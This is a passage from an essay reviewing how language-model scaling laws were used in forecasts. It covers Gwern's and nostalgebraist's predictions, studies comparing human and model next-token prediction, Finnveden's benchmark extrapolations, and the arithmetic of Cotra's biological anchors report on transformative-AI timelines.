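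In November 2021 nostalgebraist returned to the subject with *larger language models may disappoint you*. He thought everyone else was either too impressed by the idea of scaling or not impressed enough. The post sets out the enthusiasts' case, which he credits to Gwern and to bmk, a member of EleutherAI, among others. Their argument starts from the premise that loss will keep falling as models grow, and concludes that scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence.

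In *larger language models may disappoint you*, Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. He expected them to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more often, but thought little would result from it. He accepted that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models, and thought the models might one day serve as parts of a more general system.

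The prediction about reasoning now looks wrong, at least for systems built on language models, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. His remark about parts of a larger system was more accurate, since Astra's abilities come from much more than predicting text. Nobody knows how well a model of that size would reason if it were trained only to predict text.

### Which organisations followed OpenAI?

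In 2020 Gwern doubted that many organisations would change their approach to research to copy OpenAI, let alone start an arms race. Rivals had enough money, staff and computers, but he thought they lacked conviction. The table compares his opinion of each rival with the models he lists in the 2022 sequel.

| Organisation | Gwern's opinion in 2020 | Models by May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Too practical and focused on the short term | LaMDA, PaLM |
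| DeepMind | Committed to building AI piece by piece | Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo, Gato |
| Facebook | Uninterested | OPT, which it released publicly |
| Chinese companies and institutes | Hard to judge, possibly overestimated | Pangu, Wudao |

For a few months his forecast seemed right. In late October 2020 he noted that nobody had trained a comparable model even as large as Turing-NLG, which had a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. By May 2022 the forecast had clearly failed, because several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and both Google Brain and DeepMind had made scaling a priority.

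One can defend a narrower version of the forecast. GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, and no rival attempted another jump that large. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was only about three times larger than GPT-3. Gwern predicted in 2022, based on the Chinchilla results, that PaLM would remain the largest model of its type. Most rivals caught up with OpenAI without betting as heavily on scale.

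He was probably wrong to think that followers would need as much conviction as the pioneer. His own essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener argued that once people know a problem has a solution, others will find one within a few years. GPT-3 likewise showed that such a model could be built, so a company could copy it without accepting the strong scaling hypothesis.

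In the sequel, Gwern also wrongly predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups built the striking products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity pushed the large companies into releasing their own chatbots. Google merged its two AI laboratories and set them to work on a competitor. In a later note, Gwern calls this prediction his "most important wrong prediction". The arms race he had thought unlikely in 2020 did come, but it was started by a popular product after two and a half years of scaling curves had failed to start it.

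He also called China "overrated probably" in 2022. By late 2026, Chinese companies were making the best models that anyone could download, although these were still some months behind the leading American ones.

Some of his forecasts about the blessings of scale remain open. In 2022 he expected the largest vision models to become robust to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. In a 2025 note, he wrote that nobody has shown this yet and that researchers have largely dropped the subject. He also expected models to learn continually from new experience without special methods. He later judged that research supports this forecast, but that developers do not yet use continual learning in practice.

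### How proponents speak of scaling now

Gwern thinks events have largely proved him right. His 2020 essay imagined an agent whose core was a Transformer 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on text, video and other data. The agent would learn thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards for success. He asked whether people would soon be discussing such far-fetched schemes routinely, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes." The scheme involves much more than predicting text, so its success supports a broader idea than the January laws describe.

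Sutskever has moved further from the view that Gwern attributed to him. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released on November 25, 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". In his account, the scaling laws and GPT-3 appealed to companies because spending on more data and compute for pre-training would reliably produce a better model, while a research project might produce nothing.

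Sutskever gave two reasons for the change. Text for pre-training is finite, and compute has become so plentiful that the more useful question is how to use it. He had heard that companies were already using more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. He agreed that 100 times more scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything. He thought the fundamental problem was that models generalise far worse than people. He gave the example of a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

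Patel suggested that this new period would be hard to forecast. Pre-training had a clean power law that linked data, compute and parameters to loss, but he knew of no comparable relation for whatever comes next, and Sutskever did not offer one.

Eight months later, Sutskever was buying more compute for Safe Superintelligence, the company he co-founded in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that a deal with Nvidia will increase the company's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said. This doesn't contradict what he had told Patel, which was that scale needed a better method to work on. His view is now closer to what Gwern called the weak hypothesis, though it doesn't involve brain modules. He also has a commercial reason to say that the old method is running out,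 because his company is raising money to develop a new one. Nvidia invested after seeing some of the company's research, but Safe Superintelligence has not released a notable model or paper, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the new method is better.

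## What does a lower loss say about what a model can do?

The January 2020 laws predict a language model's loss, but not how well it will do what people want from it, such as answering questions, translating or writing working programs. Kaplan and colleagues left later research to establish whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where total output rises smoothly but nobody can tell from the total which inventions were responsible.

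The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, was the first large test. OpenAI considered the possibility that larger models lower the loss only by learning quirks of their training text, and rejected it because scores improved on a wide range of tasks. The pattern of improvement varied by task. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, accuracy rose smoothly with model size. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's from 76 percent to 86. Nobody could have used the loss curve to find the model size at which examples start to help.

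### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains the best-known argument that lower loss must eventually bring intelligence. He imagines a model learning to predict text one character at a time, starting from a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings the loss down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a short passage can pass for human writing. Gwern says these figures are only illustrative, based on watching small networks train.

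He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. By the time a model gets close to that, it has learned spelling and grammar, and its remaining errors concern harder things, such as whether a character in a story is still alive or whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. Each of these errors affects very few characters, so correcting them hardly changes the average loss, but he argues that a model can't correct them without something like understanding.

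His example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she likes sweet things". A model that hasn't learned which pronouns go with which names gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so the increase is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but the mistake barely changes the average loss.

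The drop in loss would be even harder to see in ordinary text. At 4.3 characters per token, 0.014 bits per character is about 0.04 nats per token. If one sentence in a hundred depended on such a pronoun, learning the rule would lower the average loss by about 0.0004 nats per token. The losses of two OpenAI training runs that differed only in their random starting values could differ by 50 times that amount.

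This supports Gwern's claim that an important ability can lower the loss only slightly, but it also makes the claim hard to use in a forecast. A model could gain the same 0.0004 nats by memorising some football results. The argument establishes that a perfect predictor would have to reason, but it doesn't establish the order in which an imperfect one will learn things.

Gwern himself had long found the argument logically sound but unpersuasive. He thought the world might not contain enough text for the rare passages that require reasoning to influence training much. He also thought a network might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely, or might have to be impossibly large before it learned anything deeper. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had started to do things that seemed to involve more than surface facts, such as learning from examples in its prompt.

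### Had GPT-3 already reached the human benchmark?

The essay places GPT-3 well short of people, but it mixes several units. Gwern overstated GPT-3's improvement on GPT-2 for the same reason. The mistake is easy to make because the GPT-3 paper plots "cross-entropy validation loss" without naming the unit.

Two checks suggest that the losses are in nats rather than bits. First, Kaplan and colleagues defined their loss in nats, and their parameter law gives 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size. That corresponds to a perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss in nats) of about 10, and GPT-2's perplexity was also about 10. Second, a smaller GPT-3 model close to GPT-2 in size has a loss of about 2.2 on the GPT-3 paper's scale, whereas its loss in bits should be above 3.

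The table converts the figures in Gwern's essay to common units, assuming 4.3 characters per token as in OpenAI's 2020 training text.

| | Nats per token | Bits per character | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 10 |
| People, by the 0.7-bit benchmark | 2.09 | 0.70 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 5.6 |
| People, if GPT-3 made twice their error | 0.86 | 0.29 | 2.4 |

By the benchmark in the main text of the essay, GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting text. The 2020 parameter law implies that a model of about 5.5 billion parameters would have been enough. Direct measurements give a similar picture. *Scaling Language Models* lists GPT-3's loss as 0.624 bits per byte on a collection of web pages and 0.802 on a collection of books, and Gopher's as 0.677 and 0.712. (In English text a byte is nearly always one character.) The largest models of 2020 and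 2021 were therefore above or below the 0.7 benchmark depending on the text.

The last row, the guess in Gwern's footnote, is less than half the low end of Claude Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which the essay also quotes. The essay's two human benchmarks differ by a factor of 2.4. The higher one had already been beaten, and the lower one was probably out of reach for people and models alike.

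### People at the prediction game

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested people on next-token prediction, the task language models are trained to do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, first examined existing estimates of human performance. One put human perplexity at 12 per word, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure was extrapolated, not measured. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how human some sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models, and extended it far beyond them. Another estimate, a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, had no source. Gwern's footnote used both, though he noted that the first was an extrapolation and that he could find no source for the second.

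In the Redwood team's first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right, while GPT-3 got 56 percent on the same collection of text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, was more accurate than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

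Some of the gap between people and the models arose because tokens are an unnatural unit for people. When the team counted only tokens that were complete words, people came considerably closer to the models. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this change was due to the awkwardness of tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, and models know far more of those than people do.

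Picking the likeliest token is still not what models train to do. They assign a probability to every token, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a passage. The second experiment worked around this by asking only for comparisons. If $h(x)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the token that actually came next, then

$$h(y) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

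because all the probabilities add up to one. The team needed only the ratios, and it estimated the sum from a sample. The smallest GPT-2 model proposed alternative tokens, 54 participants judged how likely each was compared with the true one, and the team gave more weight to alternatives that GPT-2 seldom proposed. Several language models went through the same procedure. People did worse than all of them, including a toy model with two layers.

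The second result is weaker than the first. Participants could choose from only 11 percentages, some found the scoring confusing, and the passages covered just 120 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues thought people scored poorly partly because they were bad at stating probabilities, not only because they were bad at prediction. The result also conflicts with part of Shannon's range. His two subjects may have been more skilled or better practised, and they were reading a different text.

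The study tested how well existing models predict. Critics argued online that the contest with people was unfair, since a model with only a person's reading and experience would surely lose. That is a good point about how efficiently people learn, but the study didn't test that. Oh and Linzen (2026) offer evidence that doesn't require anyone to state a probability. Researchers use language models to explain how people read, on the assumption that readers also predict the next word. As the models have become better at predicting words in recent years, they have become worse at explaining reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen argue this is because the models now predict much better than readers do.

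The people in the Redwood study could still write more coherent text than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all the ways somebody else might have continued, including synonyms and obscure names. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the team's original 2022 post, says that much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which isn't useful for most applications.

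A model can therefore predict text better than people do on average but worse on the few tokens that require thought. GPT-3's loss on web pages was 0.076 bits per byte below the 0.7 benchmark. Even if every sentence contained a pronoun like the one in Janelle's, guessing those pronouns at random would raise the loss by less than a fifth of that amount. Gwern's most careful wording avoids this problem, because he asks about a model that predicts every string as well as a person does. But an average loss can't show that any model does so.

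Human-level loss is therefore a poor milestone for forecasting. If Redwood was right, small models had passed it by 2019, when people were still better at most useful language tasks. Gwern's extrapolated dates of 2027 and 2038 were for a much lower loss that nobody had shown people could achieve.

### A million times the compute

The philosopher Toby Ord looked at the same 2020 graphs and found them discouraging. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy $a$ as one divided by the loss. Since the loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$, the compute needed for a given accuracy is

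$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Doubling the accuracy, which means halving the loss, takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million. The required data grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if its cost grows as a fixed power, but the powers they deal with are rarely above three.

Ord thinks the graphs' design hides this. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software scaled them so that each line runs from corner to corner, so the apparent steepness means nothing. He finds a similar pattern in test scores. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, each equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics contest requires multiplying compute by the same factor. He cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each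 year, but argues that they reduce only $k$ and don't change the power of 20. The move from LSTMs to Transformers seems to be an exception, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it changed the exponent too.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but it assumes the goal is to halve the total loss. If text has an entropy of around 1.8 nats per token, no amount of compute will halve a loss of 2.3. Halving only the reducible part, the loss above that entropy, takes about 47 times the compute, because it falls as $C^{-0.18}$ with Epoch AI's constants. That is a large increase, but it is roughly the size of the increase between model generations. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before it.

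The same floor weakens his claim that the 2022 results make scaling look even worse, because a floor alone could produce the bend he points to in Hoffmann and colleagues' graph.

Neither the total loss nor the reducible part measures usefulness, however, and Ord's own reply to the pessimistic reading is that usefulness may grow much faster than accuracy. If a model's value grows as $a^m$, it grows as $C^{m/20}$, so doubling the compute more than doubles the value only if $m$ is greater than 20. That condition is demanding if value rises steadily, but it may not. A program that handles a customer's request correctly nine times in ten might need so much checking that it saves no labour, while a slightly better one could replace the whole process. Kaplan and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2020, that a small drop in the reducible loss might represent a large gain in quality.

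Ord also explains why people such as Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever could be impressed by such unfavourable exponents. A big company could afford even thousands of times the compute of the largest earlier experiment, and a system that could do half of all human work would be worth far more than that compute cost. On this view, the laws made a very expensive project look predictable. Whether the project was a good investment depended on what a model could do at each level of loss, which the laws did not cover.

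### From loss to test scores

Lukas Finnveden tried to fill that gap in 2020. His essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* takes the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and asks how they would improve if OpenAI kept scaling. The first difficulty was that scores on different tests aren't comparable, because a model that guesses at random gets half the answers right on one test and none on another. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score:

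$$s = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

On a test with four choices and a maximum of 95 percent, for example, a score of 60 percent becomes 0.5. He often guessed the maximum. When he knew how well people did, he set the maximum about 5 percent above their score, and for translation he chose a somewhat arbitrary figure.

He then plotted the rescaled scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. This assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally good at other tasks, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. He thought the assumption was reasonable on average but expected small deviations on individual tests. Tay and colleagues later found some larger deviations in their T5 experiments, where models with a higher loss scored better after fine-tuning.

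Most of the 11 groups of tasks improved at similar rates. Finnveden extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-shaped curves, which flatten as they approach the maximum. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic near the maximum and the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic. The trends had not yet bent, so it was hard to tell where the S-curves should bend.

He converted loss into compute with the 2020 equation that combines model size and data. He chose it over the simpler compute law because he knew that law would soon contradict the law for data. Under the combined equation, a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times the text and 55 times the compute. Another set of constants from the same OpenAI paper would have multiplied his compute estimates by 2 to 5.

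Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that much would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 or 1 million times as much would be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. The number of parameters needed was close to Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI, which she based on a comparison of neural networks with the brain.

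He would not have been impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on just one of the tests, because a network can do well on a test by picking up statistical clues that the test's designers had not noticed. A single model that could do nearly all of them from a few examples would have impressed him more, and he expected that it could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling and routine programming. But none of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas, and he did not think that mastering the tests would be enough to automate most of the economy.

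Three groups of tasks did not fit the pattern. Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling words stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose quickly. Finnveden thought this was because each task has a single trick, and a model that has learned it gets most of the questions right. The third exception was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a short passage. People wrote its questions specifically to fool earlier language models, and only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to make progress on them.

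The exceptions also distorted OpenAI's summary graph, in which average performance seems to accelerate at the largest sizes. Ten of the benchmarks tested arithmetic, while the average group had between four and five benchmarks. When Finnveden gave each group equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's average could have mistaken sudden progress in arithmetic for sudden progress across all tasks.

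### How the extrapolation held up

The first check came in April 2022, after Google announced PaLM, which it had trained on 780 billion tokens. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (Finnveden, 2022) added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the curves. PaLM's average score was on the trend line. The model was above trend on SuperGLUE and had improved a great deal on ANLI. It was on trend for common sense and reading, and below trend for general knowledge, sentence completion and the Winograd tests, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to.

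The match was less impressive than it looked. PaLM used only about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the test covered less than one of the three to six orders of magnitude in the forecast. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from the 2020 laws, which Hoffmann and colleagues had just corrected. PaLM also benefited from two more years of work on training methods. If those methods helped, he wrote, then PaLM did slightly worse than expected by only matching the trend.

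The 2022 correction should have brought the milestones nearer, since it showed how to reach a given loss with less compute. At first Finnveden could not work out by how much. He knew of claims that ideal prediction meant a loss of about 0.7, but the new equation had a floor of 1.69. In the discussion that followed, Gwern and others worked out that the first figure was in bits per character and the second in nats per token. Converted to bits per character, the floor is about 0.57, a little below the supposed human benchmark.

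In May 2023 Finnveden redid the graphs with the 2022 equation and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks he was following. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on two tests of pronouns and reading, and about as expected on everyday common sense. The average was again on trend, though he had expected three years of improved methods to put it higher. He estimated that reaching 90 percent of the maximum would take about one more order of magnitude of compute, and reaching 95 percent about three more.

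This is a respectable record for curves fitted to eight models, but it only covers averages over a small group of tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at only about 60 times GPT-3's, so none of the models reached the part of the forecast that mattered most. The tests were also becoming too easy to be informative, and Finnveden expected to learn more from newer, harder collections such as MMLU and BIG-Bench.

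### Averages are easier to predict than tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the method on those harder collections, using results from 36 models with 11 architectures, spread over five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data and fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores. They hid the best models' results and tried to predict them from the rest. The typical error was 6 percentage points when predicting an average score one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew for predictions further ahead.

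More than half of the predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by less than 10 percent, but a minority were badly wrong, especially on tasks scored by multiple choice. When every small model scores near chance on a task, there is almost no basis for predicting how a larger one will do. The study also helps explain the 2020 argument over whether the jumps in GPT-3's scores were real, because tasks can look unpredictable with only a few models even when a longer series would show a trend.

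Epoch's researchers forecast that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80 percent at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, three times the estimated compute of GPT-4. They gave a 90 percent chance that this would happen by $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier paper that had reported good predictions from loss, and found that only 18 of them (39 percent) were predictable. They counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Among the other tasks, performance on some got worse as the loss fell, and on some it improved and then declined. Others stayed flat before improving suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend.

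The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Epoch fitted S-curves, so a task on which performance improved slowly at first and then rapidly could still count as predictable. Lourie and colleagues classed such tasks as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Epoch also got its best results for averages across tasks, where an unexpected jump on one task can offset a shortfall on another. This cancellation helps in forecasting whether models will improve in general, but not in forecasting a particular ability.

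Lourie and colleagues also found that the answer can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. Loss also doesn't always follow a clean power law on collections a model wasn't trained on. On several such collections, DeepMind's smaller models lay close to a power law, but Gopher was noticeably off it.

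Small differences in set-up also affected the trends. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another group's experiments, where three showed a different trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first set of experiments but improved steadily in the second, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, which had featured in the argument over GPT-3, seemed to have no trend in the second set, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

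Much of this evidence comes from small models. The second group's largest model had a billion parameters, and many abilities that people care about can barely be measured at that size. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement methods may make tasks more predictable, and several studies they cite found that models with the same loss usually perform alike. They advise checking that performance on a task follows a trend in the same set-up before extending that trend.

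## How did the biological anchors report use the laws to forecast dates?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, tried to estimate when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median date of about 2050.

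In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said the most important question for the foundation's grants was whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If it could, it made sense to spend more on AI risk and to focus that spending on existing institutions and neural network designs.

Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large a network would have to be, and scaling laws to estimate how much data a network of that size would need.

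### From a brain to a parameter count

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain does. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each fires about once a second. If every firing counts as one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for instance, have fewer megapixels than eyes and cost more to make.

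To convert operations to parameters, she started from existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run. She thought a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react.) Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which gives $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

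Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of benchmark scores, which did not rely on comparisons with the brain, implies a similar size of 130 trillion to 490 trillion parameters. The two forecasts differ much more on compute. At 300 trillion parameters, his equation implies about $10^{29}$ operations, while Cotra's lowest estimate was nearly a hundred times higher.

### From parameters to samples

Cotra's formula for training compute is

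$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. $P$ is the number of parameters, $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of samples the model has to train on, and $H$ is the length of each sample in subjective seconds.

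The report applies the scaling laws in the term $KP^{\alpha}$, the number of samples needed to train a model with $P$ parameters. Cotra's central values were $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the samples.

Kaplan and colleagues had published two relations that might have supplied the exponent. Cotra's 0.8 is close to the 0.74 in their overfitting rule and more than twice the 0.37 in their allocation rule. She also reviewed theoretical work, which suggested a higher exponent. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that bounds from statistical learning theory suggest data should grow in proportion to model size, an exponent of 1. Cotra gave her exponent a standard deviation of 0.2, so 0.74 and 1 are no more than one standard deviation from her estimate, while 0.37 is more than two away.

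Cotra did not use the allocation rule, even though it was the 2020 answer to the forecast's question of how to train a large model most cheaply. Her estimate of the data needed was still closer to the 2022 correction by Hoffmann and colleagues than the leading laboratories' practice was. At GPT-3's size, her formula calls for 1.7 trillion samples. If each token counts as one sample, that is more than five times the text OpenAI used and about half of the 3.7 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

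### Effective horizon length

Cotra calls $H$ the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on every token. A program learning StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. In evolution, the equivalent of one sample is an animal's life up to the point where it reproduces or fails to.

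Cotra thought any horizon length from one second to several years was plausible, and divided the range into three. Short horizons last from 1 second to 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. Each range covers a factor of 1,000, so moving from one to the next multiplies the compute by about 1,000.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the observation that people learn from far less data than GPT-3 did. She expected a transformative model to need the human ability to pick up new skills quickly. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training it into a model might take trials of similar length.

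She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning, chain them into a long argument, and then learn to produce the conclusion directly. Skills practised on short tasks might also carry over to long ones.

One of her calculations shows how much the compute estimate depends on horizon length. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training samples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knew whether 0.8 or 0.2 was a more realistic value for $q$. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which requires about 150,000 times as much compute.

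Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how the number of samples needed for training changes with the horizon, which is how far ahead the training algorithm looks when it credits an action with later rewards. In their artificial task, a network labelled handwritten digits and got an immediate reward for each correct answer. They varied the horizon from 1 step to 256 and found that the number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Cotra's formula has only the proportional part, so it could overstate how many more samples a moderately longer horizon requires. But as *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* points out, the experiment left out the scarcity of rewards in real long tasks, which would increase the number of samples needed.

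Hilton and colleagues also compared the digit task with the video game Dota 2. For efficient training, a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task. Multipliers as large as Cotra's therefore occur between tasks, whether or not horizon length explains them.

### One anchor in numbers

Cotra considered the medium horizon the most likely. Its median is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With 300 trillion parameters, the number of samples is

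$$1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

and the compute is

$$10^{16} \times 32{,}000 \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ operations.}$$

Cotra's own median for this anchor was about $3 \times 10^{34}$. She got it from a simulation that drew each input from a wide distribution.

In 2020 a dollar bought at best about $10^{17}$ operations, so this training run would have cost $2 \times 10^{18}$ dollars, more than 20,000 times the world's annual economic output. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and the compute needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the richest country's GDP.

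One percent of US GDP was about \$210 billion in 2020. The run would have cost 10 million times that, a gap of 23 doublings. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, falling prices and better algorithms together close 0.8 doublings of the gap each year, so the run becomes affordable after 29 years, in 2049.

The table repeats the calculation with other exponents. Every row uses the same number of samples for a model with 3 billion parameters, roughly the largest size for which there was good evidence, so each row extrapolates over a factor of 100,000 in model size.

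| Exponent $\alpha$ | Where it comes from | Compute (operations) | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 2020 allocation rule | $1.5 \times 10^{33}$ | 2040 |
| 0.6 | Cotra, one standard deviation lower | $2 \times 10^{34}$ | 2045 |
| 0.74 | 2020 overfitting rule | $1 \times 10^{35}$ | 2048 |
| 0.8 | Cotra's central value | $2 \times 10^{35}$ | 2049 |
| 1.0 | Theory, and the 2022 correction | $2 \times 10^{36}$ | 2053 |

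These dates are rough because the calculation leaves out economic growth and the limits Cotra placed on algorithmic progress. The differences between the dates are more reliable. Changing the exponent by one standard deviation moves the date by about four years, while replacing the medium horizon with the long one moves it by more than 12.

### The full forecast

Besides the three neural network anchors, Cotra used three others. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, about $10^{24}$ operations, which she multiplied by 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a tiny worm performing 10,000 operations a second, and that $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time over $10^{16}$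 seconds. The genome anchor uses a long horizon but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA.

| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
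| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra assigned less probability to amounts of training compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would probably have trained a transformative model by then if that were enough. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

The combined model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The exact median was 2052, but Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published a more cautious version, with a median of 2090, and a more aggressive one. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability by 2036 as 2 percent in the cautious version, 18 percent in her best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive version.

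She told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise and had attracted most of the criticism. Giving every anchor the same weight hardly changed the median date, but it changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years. The foundation cared more about early dates than about the median.

### Do brain comparisons constrain dates?

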